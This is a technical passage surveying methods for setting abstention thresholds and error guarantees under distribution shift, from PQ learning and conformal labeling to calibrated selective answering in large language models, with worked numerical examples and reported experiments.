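*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sets such a threshold for datasets in which an AI model labels some cases and people label the rest. The method, Conformal Labeling, needs a small labelled calibration set.

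1. Collect the calibration cases that the model gets wrong.
2. For any threshold on confidence, find the share of these wrong answers that would pass it.
3. Multiply this share by the model's error rate on the calibration set and by the number of new cases. The result estimates how many wrong answers would pass among the new cases.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most new answers while keeping the estimated error among them at or below the limit.

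Suppose the model was wrong on 20% of the calibration cases, and a threshold accepts 35% of those wrong answers and 700 of 1,000 new answers. The estimated number of wrong answers among the 700 is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.35 = 70, or 10%. In a test on ImageNet with an error limit of 10%, one network labelled 72.8% of the images, and 9.98% of those labels were wrong. Its overall error rate was 22.9%.

The expected error is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same population. Huang and colleagues report that the method was also robust in experiments with moderate distribution shift, but they offer no guarantee under shift. The method can fail because step 3 uses the old error rate. If wrong answers become twice as common among the new cases, and their confidence is distributed as before, the error rate among accepted answers will be about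 20% instead of 10%.

### Abstaining under arbitrary changes in the inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove guarantees that hold however much the inputs change. They call the framework PQ learning, after $P$ for the source distribution and $Q$ for the target distribution. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and produces a classifier and a rule for when to abstain. With high probability, these must satisfy

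$$\Pr_P(\text{abstain})+\Pr_Q(\text{answer and be wrong})\le\varepsilon.$$

Overlap is not required, and an adversary may even choose the target inputs. But the labelling rule must be the same in the source and the target, which excludes the hypertension example, where the diagnostic limit changes. In the basic version, the rule must also belong to a known family, such as all straight-line boundaries, and give each input a single fixed label. This last requirement excludes the screening test, where ill and healthy patients can have the same result.

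The limit on abstention applies to the source because the target might contain only unfamiliar inputs, in which case the model should abstain on all of them. The abstention rate in the target can exceed the source rate by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the source and target in the probability of any set of inputs. In the earlier two-hospital example, the share of blurred scans rises from 10% to 50%, so the distance is 0.4. A model that abstains on 1% of scans at the first hospital will abstain on at most 41% at the second. Multiplying the source rate by the largest importance weight, which is 5 here, gives a tighter bound of 5%.

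### Why unlabelled target inputs are needed

Suppose people have a disease exactly when a blood marker lies within an unknown range, and none of 1,000 source patients has the disease. The range must lie in a gap between neighbouring source values, or beyond the lowest or highest of them. If the model abstained whenever the label was uncertain, it would abstain on almost every new patient even without a shift, because almost all of them fall into some gap. Calling everyone healthy isn't safe either, because most target patients might fall into the one gap that contains the range.

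Unlabelled target inputs show which gaps contain enough new patients to matter. Suppose one gap contains 200 of 1,000 new patients and no other gap contains more than 10. The model can abstain on the 200 and call everyone else healthy. It then makes at most 10 errors on the other 800, because the whole range lies within a single gap.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to other families of classifiers with an algorithm called Rejectron.

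1. Train a classifier that makes no errors on the labelled source examples.
2. Search the family for a rival that also makes no errors on those examples but disagrees with the classifier on as many target inputs as possible.
3. Abstain on every input where the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining target inputs until no rival disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target sample.

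The true labelling rule is a possible rival because it makes no errors on the source examples. When the search stops, the true rule disagrees with the classifier's answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the target sample, so at most that share is answered wrongly. The algorithm never abstains on a source example from its training data, since all the rivals agree there, which makes it unlikely to abstain on many other source inputs. D3M, the monitor described earlier, also searches for disagreement among plausible models, but uses it to raise an alarm.

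Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler method on handwritten letters. It uses a domain classifier to find inputs typical of the target and abstains on those. They trained the letter classifier on eight lower-case letters and built two target sets, each half lower-case. The other half of the first set was capitals. For the other half of the second, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 almost identical copies of it. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on the target and abstained on few source letters.

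SelectiveNet, a network that learns to abstain without seeing target inputs, had an error rate below 1% on the set with capitals, but most of its answers on the adversarial set were wrong. Each copied image looked ordinary on its own, and only the number of copies was suspicious.

### What the guarantees cost

The guarantees need a lot of data. With $n$ labelled source examples and $n$ unlabelled target inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron abstains on at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of source inputs and answers at most a share $2\varepsilon^*$ of target inputs wrongly, where

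$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. For straight-line boundaries with ten features, $d$ is 11. With a million examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the limits are 3.6% for abstentions and 7.2% for errors. With 10,000 of each, the limits are 30% and 60%, too loose to be useful.

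Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate for every family. At that rate, halving the error takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many without shift. Label noise adds a further limit. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on 2% of cases in both the source and the target, no method can guarantee that the error rate on the target and the abstention rate on the source are both below 5%.

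Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get better bounds by giving each abstention a fixed cost $c$, where an error costs 1. Their method considers every labelling rule in the family that fits the source labels. It then chooses when to abstain so that the average cost on the target inputs is as low as possible under the worst of these rules. The calculation uses only the source examples and the target inputs. The expected cost is at most

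$$c\,D+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance.

Suppose an abstention counts as a tenth of an error, and a straight-line rule with ten features labels the scans at the two hospitals. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the bound is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.033, or 0.073, only slightly better than the 0.1 from abstaining on every scan. Kalai and Kanade also prove a version of the bound whose first term counts abstentions only on inputs more than $k$ times as common in the target, but whose second term is multiplied by $k$. No scan is more than five times as common at the second hospital as at the first, so the first term is zero when $k=5$. With a million examples of each kind, the bound is 0.0024. Given enough data, abstention is therefore unnecessary wherever overlap is good.

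Both algorithms also assume a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. Finding that classifier is NP-hard even for some simple families of classifiers, such as rules of the form "ill if any of these symptoms is present". Engineers can train a neural network instead, but they then lose the guarantee.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by assuming that the source inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. Its algorithm removes regions where target inputs are much more concentrated than that distribution allows. For linear boundaries with $k$ features, error $\varepsilon$ and no label noise, the running time grows as $k^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$, whereas earlier algorithms took exponential time. With label noise, the exponent grows roughly as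 $1/\varepsilon^4$. At an error of 10% that is 10,000, before constants, so the noisy-label result is only of theoretical interest.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends this work to sequences of actions, where a system has to decide when to stop. The system imitates an expert, as a self-driving car trained on dry roads might. It learns from recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the old environment, and of situations alone in the new one, such as dashcam footage. It follows one policy and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies, all consistent with the old recordings, would act differently. If the total penalty for a run is bounded, the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the length of the run.

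A model can meet any of these guarantees and still answer few target inputs. It may also abstain mainly on groups that are rare in the source data. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of face classifiers trained mostly on light-skinned people, and advise collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning. Their error limit is a share of all target inputs, including those on which the model abstains, so a model that answers 10% of inputs and gets half of those wrong meets a limit of 5%.

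### Requiring a minimum answer rate

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for operators who need both a low error rate among answered cases and a minimum answer rate. For example, at most 10% of the answers may be wrong, and the model must answer at least 60% of target cases. The procedure either returns a confidence threshold that meets both requirements with, say, 95% confidence, or approves none. It assumes covariate shift with importance weights no larger than a known bound.

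Some combinations of error limit and answer rate are impossible to meet, however much data one has. The highest possible answer rate is found by answering the target cases in order, from the lowest chance of error to the highest, until the average error among the answered cases reaches the limit. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of error on half of the cases, 12% on another 30%, and 40% on the remaining 20%. With a limit of 10%, it can answer at most 91% of cases, and fewer if its confidence ranks them badly. In the screening test under covariate shift, every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the model can't answer any cases and meet a limit of 10%.

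Checking an abstention threshold requires the error rate on the target cases the model answers, which can differ greatly from the source figure. Suppose a model answers 90% of sharp scans, with 3% of those answers wrong, and 60% of blurred scans, with 15% wrong. At the first hospital, where 10% of scans are blurred, 3.8% of the model's answers are wrong. At the second, where half are blurred, 7.8% are wrong. Weighting the first hospital's labelled scans to match the second's mix of sharp and blurred scans recovers the 7.8% figure.

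1. Divide the inputs into groups fixed in advance. Use part of the source and target data to estimate each group's importance weight.
2. For each threshold, take the other labelled source examples that the model would answer. With an error limit of 10%, count each wrong answer as +0.9 and each right answer as −0.1, multiplied by its weight. A negative average means that the error among answered is below 10%.
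3. Accept the threshold on this requirement only if the average is far enough below zero to allow for sampling error and for errors in the weights.
4. Count how many of the other unlabelled target inputs pass the threshold, and check that the answer rate is high enough after allowing for sampling error.
5. Among thresholds that pass both checks, return the one with the highest guaranteed answer rate. If there is none, refuse.

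Labelled source data therefore pay for the limit on errors, and unlabelled target data pay for the minimum answer rate. Let $\beta$ be the required answer rate, $s$ the gap between it and the highest possible rate, and $\kappa$ the amount by which the chance of error near that highest rate exceeds the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, a method that knows the weights needs

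$$\frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2}\ \text{labelled source examples}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\beta}{s^2}\ \text{unlabelled target inputs.}$$

Halving the gap therefore takes four times as much of both. In the example with three groups of cases, $\kappa$ is 0.40 − 0.10, or 0.3, so the first expression is about 11 times the second. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method given only a bound on the weights can work with much less data.

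### When only a bound on the weights is known

Such a method may fail however much data it has. Liu and colleagues state that, for every sample size, there are cases where a valid method must refuse at least half the time, even though the highest possible answer rate is 25 percentage points above the required rate.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the inputs are so varied that no two samples contain the same one. The model is wrong on half of the inputs and right on the other half, in a pattern too fine for any sample to reveal. The target might contain only inputs the model gets wrong, or only inputs it gets right. In both cases no weight exceeds 2 and the data look the same, but the model's error is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. A method that never approves the model in the first case therefore can't approve it in the second.

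The practical version avoids this problem by assuming that all inputs within a group have the same weight. If inputs that are difficult for the model become more common within a group, this version's guarantee can fail without any sign in the unlabelled data. Liu and colleagues simulated such shifts, and the procedure approved thresholds that broke the requirements.

### Testing the procedure

Liu and colleagues audited the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each. They also tested several methods that don't guarantee both requirements together. The last column shows the number of settings in which a method approved bad thresholds significantly more often than allowed.

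| Method | Settings with an approved threshold | Settings with too many bad approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure with true weights | 583 | 0 |
| Procedure with estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Error limit only, no minimum answer rate | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |

Neither version of the procedure approved a bad threshold, but the version with estimated weights almost always approved none. In one setting, the version with true weights approved a threshold in every run with 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576 to do the same. Some of this gap comes from other differences between the two versions. Replacing the statistical test for the error limit with one based on betting made the procedure only slightly less cautious.

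The procedure also needs more data when there are more groups. With about a million examples, it approved a threshold in every run with four groups, in 72% of runs with eight, and in none with 16 or more. But using fewer groups makes the assumption of equal weights within each group less plausible.

In one family of simulations, the amount of data required correlated strongly (0.94) with how uneven the weights were among the cases the model would answer, but hardly at all (0.03) with the overall effective sample size. An operator should therefore calculate the effective sample size for the answered cases alone, since a few huge weights among the abstentions may do little harm.

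Liu and colleagues then applied the procedure to two language models that answer questions about a given text. The source was SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia articles, and the target was NewsQA, which uses news stories. They required each model to answer at least 60% of questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure refused in all 1,000 runs for each model.

Judging by the NewsQA labels, which the procedure had not used, the models probably could not have met the requirements. With 10% error allowed, Llama-3-8B could answer only about 5% of the questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could answer about 21%, or about 53% with 20% error allowed. A method that treated its estimates as exact approved a threshold for Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of runs, and nearly 28% of the resulting answers were wrong.

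The refusals were right, but they are weak evidence that the procedure can detect an impossible task. It also refused in nearly all of the simulated settings, including hundreds where the version with true weights found a valid threshold. A refusal shows which check failed. More labelled source data may help if it was the check on errors, and more unlabelled target data may help if it was the check on the answer rate. When the requirements are impossible, the operator needs a better model or looser requirements.

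An operator who can label some target cases doesn't need the weights. Suppose a hospital fixes a threshold, labels a random sample of 200 target cases that the model answers, and approves the threshold if at most 12 answers are wrong. A threshold with a true error rate of 10% among answered cases would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would pass about 80% of the time. The test works under any kind of shift, but the hospital has to repeat it if the target changes again.

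## Do these methods work for large language models?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far assign labels from a short, fixed list. A large language model takes free text as input and usually produces free text as output. This changes what counts as an input, a class and a confidence, so engineers have to restate the assumptions behind the earlier methods before they can use them.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

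A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If a question has options A to D, the probabilities of those four letters, rescaled to add up to 1, work like a classifier's output. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for open-ended answers, because the model splits them among different wordings of the same answer. For these, engineers can sample several answers and use the share that agree as the confidence, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

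These sources of confidence differ in quality. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the figure was 82% for agreement among ten sampled answers and 62% for a score based on token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, the figures were 60% and 49%. The models were also overconfident on most tasks, with average confidence between 74% and 97% and error rates between 3% and 80%.

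### Which assumptions still make sense

Covariate shift is often plausible for complete prompts, because the right answer to a question like "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" does not depend on who asks. There are exceptions, such as questions about current office-holders, where the right answer changes over time. The model and its settings must also stay the same, since the old labels show only how often that particular system was right.

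Overlap is the harder condition to meet. Few prompts occur twice word for word, so engineers can't count how much more common a given prompt has become. Instead, they describe each prompt by a short list of numbers that captures its topic or meaning. This makes overlap more likely, but it can violate the covariate shift assumption if the numbers leave out relevant information. For example, two questions about the French Revolution can have similar descriptions even though the model answers only one correctly.

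Label shift assumes classes with a stable meaning. It can apply when a model sorts support tickets into departments, because a product fault can make one kind of ticket more common. It makes little sense for the letters of a multiple-choice test, since "A" is the right answer to unrelated questions. Using "right" and "wrong" as the classes would require wrong answers to have the same distribution of confidence before and after the shift, and there is no reason to expect that when the new questions are harder or less familiar.

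### Prediction sets from prompt embeddings

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts weighted conformal prediction to prompts. The method needs labelled source prompts and a batch of unlabelled target prompts.

1. Convert every prompt into 384 numbers with a pretrained embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers.
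2. Train a classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts, and turn its probabilities into an importance weight $\hat w_i$ for each source prompt.
3. Compute the nonconformity score of the right answer to each source prompt, here one minus the probability that the language model gives it.
4. Place each source prompt's weight at its score, and place an extra weight $\lambda$ at infinity. By default, $\lambda$ is the largest of the source weights.
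5. Use the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total as the threshold for all target prompts.

The ordinary weighted method would place the new prompt's weight at infinity. Even with 384 numbers, the classifier can separate two subjects so well that this weight dominates the total, which is the collapse described earlier. Suppose the source weights add up to 500 and the largest is 20. A new prompt with a weight of 100 would make up 100/600, or 17%, of the total, so its prediction set would have to include every answer. With $\lambda=20$ in place of the 100, the share at infinity is 20/520, or 4%, and the threshold is finite.

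The replacement makes the sets more useful but removes the exact guarantee. The method no longer returns an infinite threshold just because one prompt is unlike those in the source, but it still does so for a whole batch if the source weights are very uneven. A bound by Lin and colleagues implies that at 90% coverage the threshold is always infinite when the effective sample size is below 9, and always finite when it is 81 or more.

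Lin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that does not require exact weights. If the scores of different prompts are independent once their embeddings are known, and $\lambda$ is at least as large as every source weight, then

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi_i\,d_i\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_i$ is source prompt $i$'s share of the total weight, and $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the score distributions at its embedding and at the new prompt's. If the weighted average of these distances is 0.05, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%. Calculating the distances requires target labels. They can also be large without any shift, because easy and hard prompts within one subject have different scores, so the bound may be far below the actual coverage.

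Lin and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with six answer options per question. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with 16 open models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral and Qwen. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell well below the intended 90% on some pairs for every model, and for several models it fell short on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised the median coverage of every model and made the worst shortfalls less common, but its prediction sets were modestly larger. Results were similar across three embedding models and three classifiers.

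Coverage rose most where it had been lowest, and Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method corrects for the shift rather than merely enlarging the prediction sets. But any enlargement would produce some of this pattern, because coverage of 98% has little room to rise. Comparing the method with ordinary prediction sets of the same average size would distinguish the two explanations, but their main comparison was with ordinary sets at the same 90% target, which are smaller.

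### Moving an abstention threshold to another task

Prediction sets are less natural for open answers, which have no finite list of candidates. Engineers more often use an abstention threshold. Even recent methods for choosing this threshold assume that the calibration questions and the new questions are exchangeable (for example, Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*).

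Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested thresholds on a different dataset from the one used to set them. They used Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. They set the thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, and accepted a threshold only if the labelled data showed, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the answers given would be wrong. They then applied these thresholds to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options each. The table gives the results for Llama.

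| Labels used to set the threshold | Share of ARC questions answered |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro, with importance weights | 38% |
| 25 from ARC | 0% |
| 50 from ARC | 28% |
| 100 from ARC | 56% |
| 500 from ARC | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro and 500 from ARC together | 42% |

The MMLU-Pro threshold was stricter than necessary for ARC, so the error on ARC was probably below the limit, but the model withheld many answers it could safely have given. One hundred ARC labels were more useful than all the MMLU-Pro labels. Twenty-five were too few to set any threshold, because even if all 25 answers are right, the upper confidence limit on the error is 11%.

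A hard source task can make a model look unusable on an easier target. For Qwen and Gemma, the threshold set on MMLU-Pro allowed no answers on ARC. The shift alone does not explain this, because both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong and no threshold met the 10% limit even there. Yet Qwen was right on 87% of ARC questions and could answer 85% of them with a threshold set on ARC.

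In a second transfer, from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, again no strategy allowed any answers. Both datasets contain open questions about general knowledge, and Salem and colleagues conclude that thresholds don't transfer between such tasks. But the result doesn't show that the shift caused the failure, because thresholds set on TriviaQA labels alone also failed at every sample size they tried.

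A change as small as a new prompt can do more damage than a new dataset. Salem and colleagues kept the ARC questions but told Qwen to reason step by step. With the old threshold, the error rate on the questions it answered rose from 7% to 20%. A threshold set on labelled answers to the new prompt brought the error rate back to 7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Importance weights based on embeddings of the questions would not have helped, because the questions were identical and every weight would have been 1.

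The mix of easy and hard questions also matters. When Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, Qwen's error rate on the questions it answered exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% of trials without the change. They defined difficulty by Qwen's own confidence, which exaggerates the effect. When they used Llama's confidence instead, the figure was 31%.

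Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions prevented these failures for Qwen and Llama. Most of the benefit came from answering fewer questions. In a further test, a single threshold strict enough to leave the same share of questions answered protected each difficulty group about as well.

### A transfer that worked better

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for long answers. The method splits an answer into single claims and asks the model to state its confidence in each. If the confidence is too low, the model replaces the claim with a vaguer one that it is more confident about, or drops it. For example, "born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in 1897".

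One study chose confidence thresholds on LongFact, which asks questions on 38 subjects, and applied them to FactScore, which asks for biographies. It tested GPT-5.2, two gpt-oss models (20 and 120 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (4 and 30 billion). The share of wrong claims on FactScore stayed broadly in line with the intended limit, especially when the limit was low, though less closely than on LongFact.

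This is compatible with the results of Salem and colleagues because the two tests set different standards. Goren and colleagues checked whether the error, averaged over five models, was near the limit, so one model's error above the limit could be offset by another's below it. Salem and colleagues accepted a threshold only with statistical evidence that the error was below the limit. The procedure in the previous section that did not approve two models for news questions also required such evidence. A model that can make a claim vaguer also has more ways to lower its error than one that must answer or abstain.

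Goren and colleagues' figures also show why a model's stated confidence needs calibration before use. In a test on ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b kept only claims to which it had given a confidence above 80%. An AI fact-checker still found no support on Wikipedia for 64% of the claims in the finished text, compared with 81% without the threshold.

### Methods that receive feedback

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a threshold as cases arrive, so it seems well suited to changing prompts. It doesn't need a labelled target sample in advance, but it requires feedback after each answer on whether the answer was right, which means it isn't label-free.

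Kotte tested the adaptive method on 16 transfers between datasets, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks included finding names of people and places in text and answering general-knowledge questions. The error rate among the items the models answered was supposed to stay at or below 10%. It exceeded that limit in 14 of the 16 transfers with the old threshold, and also in 14 with the adaptive method at each of seven settings for how fast the threshold moves.

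The limit was demanding, because the models' overall error in the target was between 40% and 84%. Even with the ideal ranking described in the previous section, a model would have to abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of all inputs, where $\mu$ is the overall error and $\alpha$ the limit. This comes to 33% for an error of 40%, and 82% for an error of 84%.

The adaptive method's 10% target is for errors as a share of all inputs, including those on which the model abstains, so the error rate among the inputs it answers can be much higher. The error limit in PQ learning is also a share of all inputs.

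There is a further reason for caution about the result. Kotte gives the update as

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{t-1}+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the lowest confidence at which the model answers, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 after a wrong answer and 0 after a right answer or an abstention. With this sign, a mistake lowers the threshold and makes the model answer more, which is the opposite of what the method should do. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the 14 failures say little about adaptive conformal inference. The error averaged over all inputs also exceeded 10% in 11 of the 16 transfers at the main step size, which is what a reversed update would tend to produce.

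Kotte also tested a monitor that receives feedback on whether every answer was right, including those it withheld. It approves a threshold only when a betting test gives enough evidence that the error is below the limit, and the error never exceeded the limit in the 16 transfers. Kotte proves that feedback on only the answers that were given cannot guarantee an error below the limit under arbitrary shifts, because the next answers might all be wrong.

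Automatic checks can supply this feedback in some settings. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) assumes that a program passes or fails each output, for example by checking a legal citation or a calculation. The paper's guarantee covers only the mistakes that the program can detect.

### SHIFT-JEV

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets abstention thresholds without labels from the target, using labelled data from two other tasks as stand-ins for a future shift. Its language models choose from a list of options, such as the possible intents behind a customer's message, and return a probability for each.

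1. Fine-tune the model on four ordinary tasks, and fit a temperature on held-out data from them.
2. Train a second, simple model to predict mistakes from features such as the top probability, its lead over the runner-up and the number of options. Its training data come from the four tasks and the two stand-ins, which are science questions and the recognition of emotions.
3. On other labelled examples, find one threshold for the ordinary tasks and one for the stand-ins. Each must keep the error among answered below the limit with 90% confidence.
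4. For a new input, measure how far its embedding is from those of the ordinary tasks. Use the ordinary threshold if it is close, and the stricter of the two if it is far away or a monitor has detected a shift.

Saeed and colleagues tested this on nine shifted datasets. Some had new tasks or different class frequencies, while in others only the order or wording of the options changed. They used three training runs per dataset, which gave 27 tests per model. The table gives results for a limit of 10%. "One threshold" means a single threshold set on the ordinary and stand-in data together. The last row uses SHIFT-JEV's predicted risk with the stricter threshold for every input.

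| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: answer rate; error among answered | Tests above 10% | Qwen3-4B: answer rate; error among answered | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, one threshold | 43%; 16.0% | 15 | 56%; 7.7% | 5 |
| Predicted risk from probabilities and number of options, one threshold | 38%; 6.4% | 5 | 56%; 4.8% | 3 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33%; 5.2% | 4 | 60%; 6.2% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV, always the stricter threshold | 33%; 5.8% | 3 | 53%; 3.8% | 2 |

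Learning to predict mistakes helped the smaller model most. One likely reason is that a top probability of 60% means something different with two options than with 77 options. Choosing a threshold based on how far the input was from familiar data made almost no difference. Always using the stricter threshold gave the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so the finding needs a new test.

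Results on the hardest tasks were much worse than the averages. When the smaller model had to choose among 77 banking requests or 20 financial topics, even its most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. No threshold can make the model useful on those tasks. SHIFT-JEV never exceeded a 5% limit, but only because it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one.

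The approach relies on the real shift resembling the stand-ins, and Saeed and colleagues offer no guarantee for other shifts. When they removed the right option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, SHIFT-JEV abstained on only about 40% of cases.

Two earlier methods worked well in this setting. The temperature fitted on the ordinary tasks lowered the average expected calibration error on the shifted data from 12.6% to 8.7% for the smaller model and to 7.8% for the larger one. A test that compared the model's current and old frequencies of choosing each option detected 95% to 99% of changes in class frequency. Monitors of confidence and embeddings missed these changes.

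### How far the results apply to stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Llama 2 and Falcon date from 2023, and both Salem and colleagues and Saeed and colleagues tested abstention on models with at most 8 billion parameters. More capable models make a given error limit easier to meet. In Kotte's tests, the average error of Qwen2.5 fell from 49% with 3 billion parameters to 36% with 14 billion. A model with lower error needs to abstain less, but lower error doesn't show that an old threshold or temperature will suit a new task.

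GPT-5.2 is the strongest model in these studies, and only Goren and colleagues tested it. Their transfer result is an average over five models, so it doesn't show how well the threshold worked for GPT-5.2. They also reused the threshold unchanged rather than correcting it with unlabelled target prompts. None of these studies tests a label-free correction on the leading models of late 2026.
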